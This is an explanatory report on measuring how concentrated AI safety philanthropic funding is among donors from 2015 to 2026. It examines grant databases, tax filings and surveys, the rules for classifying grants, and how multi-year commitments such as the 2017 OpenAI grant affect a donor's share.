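# Measuring how concentrated AI safety funding is among donors, 2015 to 2026

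## What is measured, and who the funders are

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it happens in AI companies, universities and government institutes, and much of it in nonprofits, which depend largely on donations. Those donations come from fairly few people. Funding concentration is the share of the field's total funding that comes from its largest source, or its few largest sources.

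The best-known figure comes from *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, a December 2024 blog post for potential donors by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd wrote that more than 50% of philanthropic AI safety funding came from one source, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. In the version on the 80,000 Hours website, he added that the money came "via Open Philanthropy", which advises Good Ventures on its grants and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

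*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published by Coefficient Giving in October 2025, shortly before it took its current name, describes the organisation and Good Ventures as "currently a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" but does not give a figure.

Both texts appeal to new donors, and a more concentrated field makes that appeal stronger, which is a reason to read them carefully but hardly a reason to disbelieve them. Todd had just evaluated applications for another funder, and Coefficient Giving knows its own grants better than outsiders do. Still, neither text is a study of concentration, and "more than 50%" could mean anything from a slim majority to nearly all of the funding. Todd also guessed that organisations outside Good Ventures' scope had been able to reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic capital. If Good Ventures held all the rest, its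 share was about three quarters. But other funders also turn down whole categories of work, so Todd probably meant a lower share than that.

In the same post, Todd wrote that organisations that can take Good Ventures' money often get 80% of their funding from it. This figure measures how much a single grantee depends on the donor, and is easy to confuse with the headline claim. It can be far higher than the donor's share of the field because other organisations get nothing from that donor. Todd gave the Center for AI Safety as an example of an organisation with no Open Philanthropy money.

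Donors want these figures so they can see what the largest funder leaves uncovered. Coefficient Giving claims that it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants, partly because some good projects fall outside the foundation's scope. Grantees use the figures to judge how much losing one funder would hurt them. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more. The research nonprofit FAR.AI mentioned having multiple funders in the title of its 2026 funding announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

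Critics of the largest funder also use the figure, arguing that if one organisation supplies most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits to one such mistake. It was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and it says it is glad that a smaller fund was already active in that area. A defender can reply that the percentage is high because other rich people have given so little. Both arguments depend on the percentage being accurate, although it can't settle the dispute.

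### Four choices behind one percentage

Calculating the share of AI safety funding that comes from one donor requires choosing a numerator, a field total and a period, and deciding whether to count donors or grantmakers.

A *donor* is the person or foundation that provides the money. A *grantmaker* is the person or organisation that chooses the grants, whether or not the money is theirs. Todd named a donor, while Coefficient Giving named both a grantmaker and a donor, which overlap heavily but are not the same. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes Good Ventures as "our main funder", which allows for others, and by October 2025 the organisation was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Their grants belong in a count of what Coefficient Giving chooses, but not in a count of what Good Ventures pays for.

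Even for a single donor, it can be unclear which gifts belong in the numerator. Forbes India reports that most of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving flows through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds. A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in and later recommends grants, which the charity sends out, often without naming the donor. Counting only grants from Good Ventures misses that money, and may also miss gifts that Moskovitz makes through other people's grant processes. Todd listed Lightcone, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, among the groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate grant process, listed a recommendation of just over $3 million for Lightcone with Moskovitz as the source. That money counts towards the share Todd was talking about if the donor is the couple, but it may not if the donor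 is the foundation.

A funder's share also depends on the total for the field. Todd's total covers only philanthropy, excluding government and industry. Even within philanthropy, someone has to decide which grants count as AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations include longevity research and a conference on applied category theory alongside work on AI, so counting a funder's whole list will overstate its share of the field.

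The period matters because a grant can be approved in one year and paid out over several. A *commitment* is a grant's full value when it is approved, and a *payment* is the money that goes out in a given year. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work. The full amount counts towards 2025 if measured as a commitment, but only about a third does if measured as payments in equal annual instalments.

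Some commitments never turn into payments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that under a fifth of the recommended money had been distributed, a little over half was awaiting distribution, and most of the rest depended on matching gifts from other donors. The fund recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It had awarded $60,000 of this in advance, and the other $696,000 would follow only if outside donors gave too.

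BlueDot also makes grants, so it is an *intermediary*, an organisation that receives donations and grants them on to others. A total that includes both Coefficient Giving's grant to BlueDot and BlueDot's grants to individuals counts some dollars twice. Manifund warns of such overlaps in its own table, but judges them too small to change the overall picture.

A hypothetical field shows how much depends on these choices. In one year, an adviser recommends $50 million of grants funded by the largest donor, A, and $10 million funded by other donors. A also puts $5 million into a pooled fund, other donors add $5 million, and the fund grants out all $10 million. Other donors give another $30 million directly, so projects receive $100 million in total.

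| Counting rule | Largest funder ($m) | Field total ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's money, including its half of the pooled fund | 55 | 100 | 55% |
| A's money, treating the pooled fund as a donor in its own right | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Grants to projects that the adviser recommends | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| A's money as in the top row, but payments only, if $15m of A's direct grants is one award spread evenly over three years | 45 | 90 | 50% |
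| A's money as in the top row, with $100m of company spending added to the total | 55 | 200 | 27.5% |

The money given in this field is the same in every row, and only the rules for counting it change. The claim that more than half comes from A is true in the top row, narrowly false when the pooled fund counts as a donor or when only payments are counted, and far from true when company money is included. A critic and a defender of A could each choose a row that supports their view and report it accurately.

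### The funders

Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011. Tuna also chairs Coefficient Giving, which grew out of the foundation's partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Forbes India reports that Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the couple's grants, and that its new name reflects its wish to serve many donors. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it works on.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other individual donor who appears throughout the records, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give. Its evaluators estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional sum, the donor decides how far to trust each evaluator, and an algorithm turns the two sets of judgements into proposed amounts. The donor can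 adjust those amounts before paying. Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round. In the main round of 2026, Moskovitz joined him and supplied a little under half of the recommended money, so attributing all of SFF's grants to Tallinn would now overstate his share and understate Moskovitz's.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), started in 2017, pooled money from large and small donors to make small grants to individuals and new projects. *EA Funds organisational update* records that Open Philanthropy had supported and shared staff with EA Funds, the organisation that ran LTFF. EA Funds closed LTFF in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The managers say in *Closing the LTFF* that about a quarter of the remaining money would seed the new fund and most of the rest would go out through Lightcone Commons, a new platform with a grant process like SFF's.

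According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, this fund has relied since 2023 on two others, LTFF and a Longview Philanthropy fund that is also closing. A small donor's money could therefore also pass through two funds before reaching a researcher.

Longview mainly advises wealthy people. It designs their giving plans and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them, though it also runs its own funds. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), founded in 2023 by JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. The fund publishes running totals but hardly any itemised grants, so its money is hard to trace. Manifund, also founded in 2023, is a platform where projects post public proposals. Donors either fund the projects directly or give a budget to a "regrantor", who chooses grants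 independently. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund is a small funder itself and also compiles the bulletin of AI safety funders, one of the field's records of funding.

Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. It also funds animal welfare and invests for profit, and it isn't seeking donations. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research. Manifund notes that the foundation's wider AI portfolio includes safety research but leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress.

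The Future of Life Institute is a California nonprofit that makes grants and has also received them. According to Forbes India, Tuna and Moskovitz gave it $1 million about a decade ago for work on AI risk.

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify because it is a nonprofit whose wealth comes from a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. It could be counted as philanthropy or industry, depending on whether funders are classified by legal form or by source of wealth. The foundation plans to give heavily to what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models and defences against biological and cyber attack. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising resilience grants, but as of 1 November, Manifund had found no published list of them.

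### The order of work

Testing Todd's claim takes six steps, and their order matters because an early error carries through to the end. The first is to collect the records of who gave what to whom. The next is to decide which of those grants were for AI safety, which determines the philanthropic total. The money then has to be traced through intermediaries back to the donors who supplied it, and anything that appears twice has to be removed. The last steps are to compute the shares and the indices that summarise them.

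The result needs checking against the accounts of the organisations that received the money, since a grant that no funder disclosed may still appear in a grantee's income. It is better to add company, government and academic spending last, once the philanthropic figure is sound, because including it can greatly reduce the largest donor's share even if that donor gives the same amount.

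## Finding the records: grant databases, published lists, tax filings and surveys

AI safety has no central register of grants, so anyone measuring concentration has to build one from funders' websites, tax returns and other people's spreadsheets. The largest funder's grants need the most care, because an error in them also changes every other funder's share.

### The largest funder's database

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate list of grants for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these lists contain the "vast majority" of the grants each fund has made, and new entries typically go up within a few months. The organisation sometimes waits for a grantee to make its own announcement, and it combines some similar grants into one entry. In rare cases it leaves out a grant because publicity could put the grantee at risk or make the work much less effective.

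An older version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, gives one more specific reason for not publishing some grants, which is that some grantees work on contentious political issues and their opponents could use the information to prepare. This applies more to AI policy groups than to most technical researchers, so the missing grants are probably not a random sample. The older policy also mentions delays from a backlog of pages. Since 2023 the organisation has left individuals' names off most entries, though it still gives the amount and focus area.

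Open Philanthropy's grants database used to be available as a single file. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* describes the file's five columns as grant, organisation, focus area, amount and date. It has no column for the donor or the length of the grant. The file also includes contracts and investments, which aren't donations, so anyone totalling the amounts has to remove those rows first.

A grant's length, if it is given at all, appears in the written summary. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Virtue AI NeurIPS Prizes* page lists $600,000 "over three years" for the Centre for the Governance of AI as a single entry. Coefficient Giving stopped writing summaries for most grants in mid-2025, so it is harder to find the lengths of recent grants, which include the largest ones.

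Amounts can also change long after publication. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*, a copy of one entry on a site that aggregates grant data, shows a total of $444,000. The summary beneath it describes three grants totalling $408,971, made to three organisations in support of one research project, and ends with a note that the amount was updated in September 2025. Copies of the database downloaded before and after that update have different figures, so it is worth saving a dated copy of each download. Because the record names only one of the three recipients, a count by grantee would credit that organisation with all of the money.

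The database's most important omission is money from donors other than Good Ventures. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy explained that it generally left this money out because it did not want to take credit for those donors' giving. It said the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work and that it might retire it. The database is therefore suitable for counting Good Ventures' own giving, but it undercounts the total that Open Philanthropy recommends, and the undercount grows as Open Philanthropy takes on more donors.

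### What the other funders publish

After each round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of recipients, recommended amounts and the donor behind each recommendation. Because it identifies the donors, the list is more useful than Coefficient Giving's database for tracing money. But it records recommendations rather than completed payments, and it comes out months after applications close.

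EA Funds has recorded the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in a public database and in an older series of payout reports. According to the announcement *EA Funds has a public grants database*, the database gives the fund, grantee, amount and a short project summary for every public grant. In the payout reports, managers explained their reasoning, but the reports took a lot of staff time and EA Funds no longer writes them regularly. They are still the better source for grant terms. For example, Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* describes a $40,680 grant for nine months of university tuition, from September 2023 to June 2024, a period that was mostly over by the date in the report's title. Gaps in these records have little effect on a field total because the grants are small. Even at the fund's replacement, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants rarely exceed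 $300,000.

Manifund's ledger has the shortest delay, because proposals and grants are public on the platform from the start and a grant can go through in days. The ledger also shows which regrantor chose a grant, but not always whose money the regrantor was spending, since larger funds also make grants through the platform.

Longview Philanthropy is a much bigger problem. Manifund's bulletin ranks it second only to Coefficient Giving in 2025, with over $60 million. No public list accounts for that sum. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post inviting donations to Longview's funds, says that Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors. Longview uses those funds for "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Outsiders therefore have the total but can't check which of the grants were for AI safety, or whether another funder has already counted them.

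Some funders no longer exist. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began in February 2022 and closed that November when the exchange went bankrupt. Its website is gone, but archived copies preserve the grants list, which records what the fund had promised by a certain date. Some grantees never received all their money, and others had to return it in the bankruptcy. A cautious count that stops at 1 August 2022 gives about $32 million for AI safety, but even this may be too high if some of those grants went unpaid.

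### Tax returns

Of these records, only US tax returns are required by law. Private foundations such as Good Ventures file Form 990-PF every year. The form itemises the grants paid that year and, separately, those approved for later payment. It is the only public source designed to separate commitments from payments.

Tax filings are also slow to appear. A foundation whose year ends in December has until the following May to file and can extend this to November, so a return for 2025 may not exist until late 2026, and it then has to reach the public sites. The news organisation ProPublica offers digitised data for filings processed since 2012 through its free search tool, Nonprofit Explorer, but warns that amended returns may be missing.

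Charities that aren't private foundations file the ordinary Form 990 and list their US grants on an attachment called Schedule I. It gives each recipient's name, address and tax number, along with the grant's amount and purpose. The stated purpose can be too vague to be useful. A schedule on ProPublica's site lists almost $4 million to the news outlet The Markup, with the purpose "Program Grant". If a university received a grant with that label, a reader couldn't tell from the schedule whether the money was for AI safety.

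It can also be hard to know whose tax return lists a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that the company employing most of its staff generally does not pay grants itself. It sends recommendations to a related grantmaking entity or to outside partners, including the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. The last two host donor-advised funds, so a grant that Tuna and Moskovitz paid for could appear in public tax records with nothing linking it to them.

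Tax returns are best for checking totals from two or three years ago and for finding recipients that a funder's own website leaves out, but they are a poor basis for a current estimate.

### Compilations and surveys

Several people have already tried to collect these records in one place. Vipul Naik's Donations List Website is an older collection of publicly announced donations, with open data. The site announced in *EA Grants Database* gathers the published data of major funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. A script that runs in seconds keeps it up to date. This saves a lot of copying, but the script can't find grants that funders don't publish. A compiler who takes rows from both a funder and an aggregator will also need to remove duplicates.

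A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, mostly lists requests for money rather than grants already made. *Open Thread 441*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a public repository of AI safety funding opportunities, where people share evaluations and donors coordinate. Its listings are useful for finding organisations that ought to appear somewhere in the data, but only the awards from its own $1 million round belong in a total of grants.

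Hand-made surveys such as Manifund's bulletin cover funders that publish no list of grants, but they use whatever figures are available. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is a sum of public grants, while its figure for Longview is based on a staff member's statement of how much money the organisation "directed". The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is listed at $10 million, a third of the $30 million it had raised over three years, with no information on how much of that had been paid out. The 2026 estimates are looser still. Longview's is roughly twice the rise in a counter on its website between January and June.

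Manifund discloses all this in its footnotes, and a rough figure for Longview is far better than a zero. But the numbers in one column don't all measure the same thing, and people who copy the table usually omit the footnotes.

### Two totals that don't match

For two recent years, an outsider's count of Coefficient Giving's public grants can be compared with the organisation's own total to see how much difference these gaps make.

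In a count updated in January 2025, an independent analyst found $63.6 million of AI safety grants for 2024 in the public database. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, says the funder committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024. The funder's figure is more than two and a half times the analyst's, so its share of the field would change considerably depending on which is used.

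For 2025 the mismatch goes the other way. Manifund's bulletin arrived at about $400 million from public grants, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million.

Late publication must explain some of the 2024 gap. If entries take a few months to appear, a count made in January will miss many grants from the autumn. A narrower count of technical grants, made in late 2024, came to $28 million. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the year had two months left and that some approved grants weren't on the website yet. Open Philanthropy later put its technical research commitments for the full year at roughly $50 million.

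If the January count missed a whole quarter and approvals came evenly through the year, adding the missing quarter would raise the total from $63.6 million to about $85 million, only half of $168 million. The delay could explain the whole gap only if it were much longer or the end of the year were much busier.

Other donors' money made up about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 across all its causes. If the proportion was the same for AI safety, including that money would raise the $85 million to $100 million. That may be an overestimate, because the organisation's main joint venture with other donors that year was a fund against lead poisoning.

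That leaves $68 million, which is most likely explained by differing categories. The organisation's own figures for 2024 support this. If about $50 million of the $168 million went to technical research, the other $118 million presumably went to security and fieldbuilding. Much of the fieldbuilding money came from a team called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which paid for courses, career support and research mentorship. Its grants had their own focus area in the database, so a search for grants labelled as AI risk would miss them.

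The categories can differ in the other direction too. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* includes national policy, safety standards and international coordination in the funder's AI work, but the description of the $168 million figure doesn't mention policy. If the funder left out policy grants and the analyst included them, the real difference between the two counts is larger than $104 million.

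Unpublished grants may well explain part of the gap, but their contribution is harder to estimate because no public source shows it. To explain the whole gap, they would have to make up 62% of the year's money, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of publishing the "vast majority" of grants. However, that policy refers to the number of grants, so it would still allow a few very large ones to go unpublished.

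The distinction between commitments and payments explains very little of the gap between the two totals. Both count commitments, since the database lists a multi-year grant's full value in one entry. Coefficient Giving says that over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have ultimately received funding, and that in 2024 the median wait for payment ranged from 22 days for US nonprofits to 76 for universities abroad. These delays could move some payments into the next calendar year, but they could not account for $100 million.

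The 2025 mismatch is easier to explain. The public count is too high, so the cause can't be late entries, withheld grants or missing donors, which would all make it too low. Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the second fund supports cross-cutting work that falls outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, so only some of its money is for AI safety. The first fund may also include policy grants that the $351 million leaves out.

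The $49 million difference is the net result of errors in both directions. If $30 million of 2025 grants were missing from the public lists, for example, the bulletin would have to include $79 million that the funder puts outside its three categories. This is a practical concern because of money from other donors. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, more than double the year before, though this figure again covers all causes.

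Repeating the 2024 count on today's fund pages, using the analyst's original categories, would take fairly little work and settle much of this. Any growth in the total since January 2025 would come from late entries and revised amounts. Adding the capacity-building grants would then show how much of the remaining difference is a matter of definition. Until someone does this, the funder's own totals are the better measure of what it commits to the three categories it names, while the public lists show more clearly where individual grants went.

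### Grants that last several years

Even a complete list of grants can give a misleading picture of a donor's share of funding in a single year. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety lab Redwood Research. The two awards add at least $138 million to one year if they are counted when approved, but about $58 million to the first year if they are spread evenly over their terms.

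In a hypothetical field, the largest funder gives $50 million a year in one-year grants and all other funders combined give the same, so the largest funder's share is normally 50%. In year 1, it also approves a single grant of $60 million. The table shows its share under four conventions.

| Convention | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant booked in year 1 | 69% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
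| Grant spread over a three-year term | 58% | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| Grant spread over a two-year term | 62% | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| Dollars averaged over the latest three years | 58% | 58% | 58% | 50% |

Booking the whole grant at once makes the field appear to become much more concentrated and then recover within a year, even though the recipient was spending the same grant throughout. Spreading the grant over its term avoids this, but it requires knowing the term of every large grant, which the database doesn't record. It also assumes that grantees spend evenly, which a fast-growing organisation won't do.

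Averaging works without knowing the length of each grant, but it treats two-year and three-year grants alike and is slow to reflect real growth. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A three-year average would put 2026 at about $506 million, about half the expected level. The average also has to be of dollars, because averaging yearly percentages gives small years as much weight as big ones. Averaging the three percentages in the first row this way gives 56%.

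The best compromise is probably to spread only large grants, say those above $5 million, over their terms, since there are few enough to look up each term by hand. The unadjusted commitments should appear alongside the spread figures, because commitments show who was making decisions in a given year, while the spread figures come closer to showing whose money grantees were spending. The same convention has to apply to every funder. Spreading the largest funder's grants while counting everyone else's in full in the year of approval would make the field look less concentrated in any year when the others approve long grants.

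### What to record for each grant

Seven fields are enough for all the later steps. Epoch AI's renewal shows how many of them can be filled in even for a well-publicised grant.

| Field | Epoch AI's renewal |
|---|---|
| Donor | Unknown |
| Grantmaker | Coefficient Giving |
| Recipient | Epoch AI |
| Amount | $68 million |
| Approval date | Unknown; September 2026 or earlier |
| Term | Three years |
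| Source | Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post |

Good Ventures is the obvious guess for the donor, but the record should mark it as a guess. The source field should include the date the page was accessed, because funders revise old entries. If one entry covers several recipients, each recipient needs its own row, even if the individual amounts have to be left blank.

Some signs of an incomplete dataset are easy to spot. If there are fewer grants in the last few months, the likely reason is publication delay, and the compiler should wait before making claims about that period. If a funder's stated total is far above the sum of its rows, grants are missing or the categories differ. Other signs are that Longview has no rows or that a funder appears only as a round number.

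A donor column with no blanks is also suspect. Funders rarely name the donors behind a grant, so someone has probably filled in the grantmaker's name instead.

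## Deciding which grants count as AI safety

After collecting the grants, a compiler decides which ones to include in the field total. Two careful people can classify the same grants differently and get different shares for the largest donor.

### One definition and its critics

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, limits AI safety to work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future). It leaves out effects on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. McAleese, who produced the $63.6 million count for 2024, told a commenter that he thinks work on the excluded topics is highly valuable, but more visible and so probably less neglected.

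One reader objected to the post's opening line, which describes AI safety as a field concerned with preventing negative outcomes from AI and making sure it is beneficial. The reader argued that AI safety is one branch of research and development within a wider effort that also includes governance, information security and activism, and suggested calling the whole effort "AI risk mitigation". Another reader thought the post excluded too much, because mass unemployment, autonomous weapons or political deepfakes could destabilise societies and make a war between major powers more likely.

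The complaint about the name barely affects the arithmetic as long as the compiler states what the total includes. The exclusions could change the result a lot, because many funders with no interest in extreme risks pay for research on unemployment and disinformation. Counting all of that research would shrink the largest donor's share. A workable compromise is to count such a grant only when the funder or recipient says that reducing extreme risks is one reason for it.

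### Four rules for sorting grants

The easiest rule to apply is to accept the funder's own label. Manifund does this for Coefficient Giving by adding up two of its funds, and anyone who repeats the sum on the same day should get the same total. But funders draw their categories differently. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* fund lists technical research, governance, capacity building and projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrived soon, while biosecurity has a separate fund. The OpenAI Foundation puts biosecurity inside its AI resilience programme. If both funders paid for the same disease surveillance project, the label rule would count only the OpenAI Foundation's grant as AI safety.

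Classifying grants by the recipient's main purpose applies the same rule to every funder. An independent analyst used this method for the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for funding in 2025, assigning each to one or two cause areas based on its website. The analyst considered only the last two years of each organisation's work, partly because many earlier grantees had since moved into AI. The minimum estimate for each cause counts only funding for organisations that clearly worked mainly or entirely on it. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that had it as one of two causes, and the best guess is the midpoint.

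| Cause area | Minimum ($m) | Maximum ($m) | Midpoint ($m) | Midpoint as share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.2 | 30.6 | 29.4 | 86% |
| Biosecurity | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.2 | under 1% |
| Various | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 6% |

AI's share therefore lies between 82% and 89%. The gap between its minimum and maximum is about $2.5 million, the same as the other three gaps combined, so every organisation with two causes had AI as one of them.

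This range is narrow, but it covers all AI grants, not just AI safety grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists a 2025 SFF grant of $170,000 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. "Responsible AI" often refers to fairness and similar concerns. If that is the lab's main work, the grant counts as AI in the table but doesn't meet McAleese's definition. The grant is only half a percent of the round, so it would take many like it to change the total much. Counting the whole round as AI safety causes a bigger error. Manifund intends to count only AI safety grantmaking, but its row for SFF shows 89 grants and $35 million, which looks like the entire round and is probably about $5 million too high.

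Classifying grants by the recipient's main purpose works well for small nonprofits but badly for universities. It would exclude a grant to an AI safety lab at Cornell, because Cornell's main purpose isn't AI safety. In principle, the purpose of the individual grant is the best guide for every recipient, because the total is supposed to measure money given for AI safety. But many grants have no useful description, and general support has no purpose beyond funding whatever the recipient does.

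Some compilers count a fixed fraction of a fund's total when the fund makes hundreds of small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants from 2017 to 2026, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. McAleese estimated that about two thirds of the LTFF's grants were related to AI safety, so he counted about $4.3 million of the $6.67 million it granted in 2023. Counting the full amount would have raised the field total by less than $2.5 million.

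A fixed fraction becomes inaccurate when a fund's priorities change. McAleese put AI safety at only about half of LTFF's spending since 2017, which suggests that the share had already risen by 2023. *Closing the LTFF* describes the fund as having a broad remit but coming to focus mostly on AI risk over its last few years. In a reply to the forum question *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, a representative of the fund agreed that grants outside AI and biosecurity were rare, and added that biosecurity grants had become fairly rare too. Two thirds is therefore probably too low for the fund's final years.

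The same mistake produces a larger error with a larger fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) gives an expected total of $19.86 million for that round, of which McAleese counted $13.2 million, or 66%, as AI safety. Applying 66% to the 2025 round gives about $23 million, over $6 million less than the organisation-by-organisation count. Some of this gap may come from McAleese's narrower definition, but SFF's grants also seem to have shifted towards AI.

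The best default is to classify a grant by its recorded purpose, or by the recipient's main purpose if it is general support. Funders' labels are useful for finding grants that might count. For small funds, it is acceptable to count a fixed fraction of grants as AI safety if someone re-estimates the fraction each year from a sample.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant in response. As part of a partnership between the two, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with another board member. Open Philanthropy acknowledged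 that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI. It thought general support was likely to be beneficial in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership.

The four sorting rules lead to different results for this grant. All of it counts under the funder's label, because Open Philanthropy placed it within its work on potential risks from advanced AI. None of it counts under the recipient's main purpose, unless one judges that purpose by OpenAI's stated mission of building safe AI rather than by what its staff mostly did. Under the grant's purpose, it counts if one accepts that Open Philanthropy was paying for influence over safety. Counting a fixed fraction would require estimating what share of its budget OpenAI spent on safety at the time.

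Critics doubted that the grant to OpenAI helped at all. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI was probably not working on problems highly relevant to superintelligence. If so, presenting its work as a path to safe superintelligence would draw attention and money away from groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. But a safety grant still counts as safety funding even if it backfires. A better reason to exclude this one is that it was general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, including making AI more capable.

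Whether to count the OpenAI grant matters because the field was so small. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records a grant of just under $2 million with the same focus area, also from March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years, awarded that October. OpenAI received 84% of the money in these three grants. McAleese cites an earlier estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, which is too low to include even one full instalment of the OpenAI grant.

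As a hypothetical example, if the largest donor supplied half of that $9 million, adding one instalment would raise its share from 50% to 76%, and adding the whole commitment would raise it to 88%. A figure for 2017 is therefore nearly meaningless without an explanation of how the OpenAI grant was counted.

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, another AI company, is an investment, so it doesn't belong in a total of grants, even though the company presented itself as focused on safety. Forbes India reports that he took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and that his stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. He, Tuna and their foundation own no part of OpenAI. If Moskovitz and Tuna later give away the proceeds from Anthropic, those gifts will count in the year they are made.

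### Other borderline categories

Adding a category of grants raises a donor's share only if the donor supplies a larger part of that category than of the existing total. If a donor supplies 50% of the total, adding a category in which it supplies 80% of the money will raise its share, and adding one in which it supplies 20% will lower it. This comparison often shows whether a share will rise or fall even when the exact amounts are unknown.

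Talent and movement-building grants probably raise Good Ventures' share more than any other category here. Coefficient Giving has given more than $400 million through its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund. That is more than ten times everything LTFF granted in nine years, although only part of it was for AI safety and some may have come from other donors. Dropping that fund would not remove all talent and movement-building grants, because the AI fund also lists capacity building. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers capacity building in technical research, governance, information security and the economics of AI. Many of the grants are expected to include some direct work in those fields, but that is not their main purpose.

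One reason to count grants for training and movement-building as AI safety funding is that research organisations need trained people. On that basis, including a course on AI safety is easy to defend. Including general movement-building requires an assumption about what work its participants will go on to do, because a student group for effective altruism may produce more global health workers than AI researchers.

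Counting policy centres that study AI along with other technologies could raise or lower Good Ventures' share. SFF gave $189,000 in general support in 2023 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works on much more than AI. Good Ventures has said it isn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has recommended such work to other donors. Counting groups that do this work lowers Good Ventures' share, but it may raise the share of grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Counting the large research centres that Good Ventures does support raises its share.

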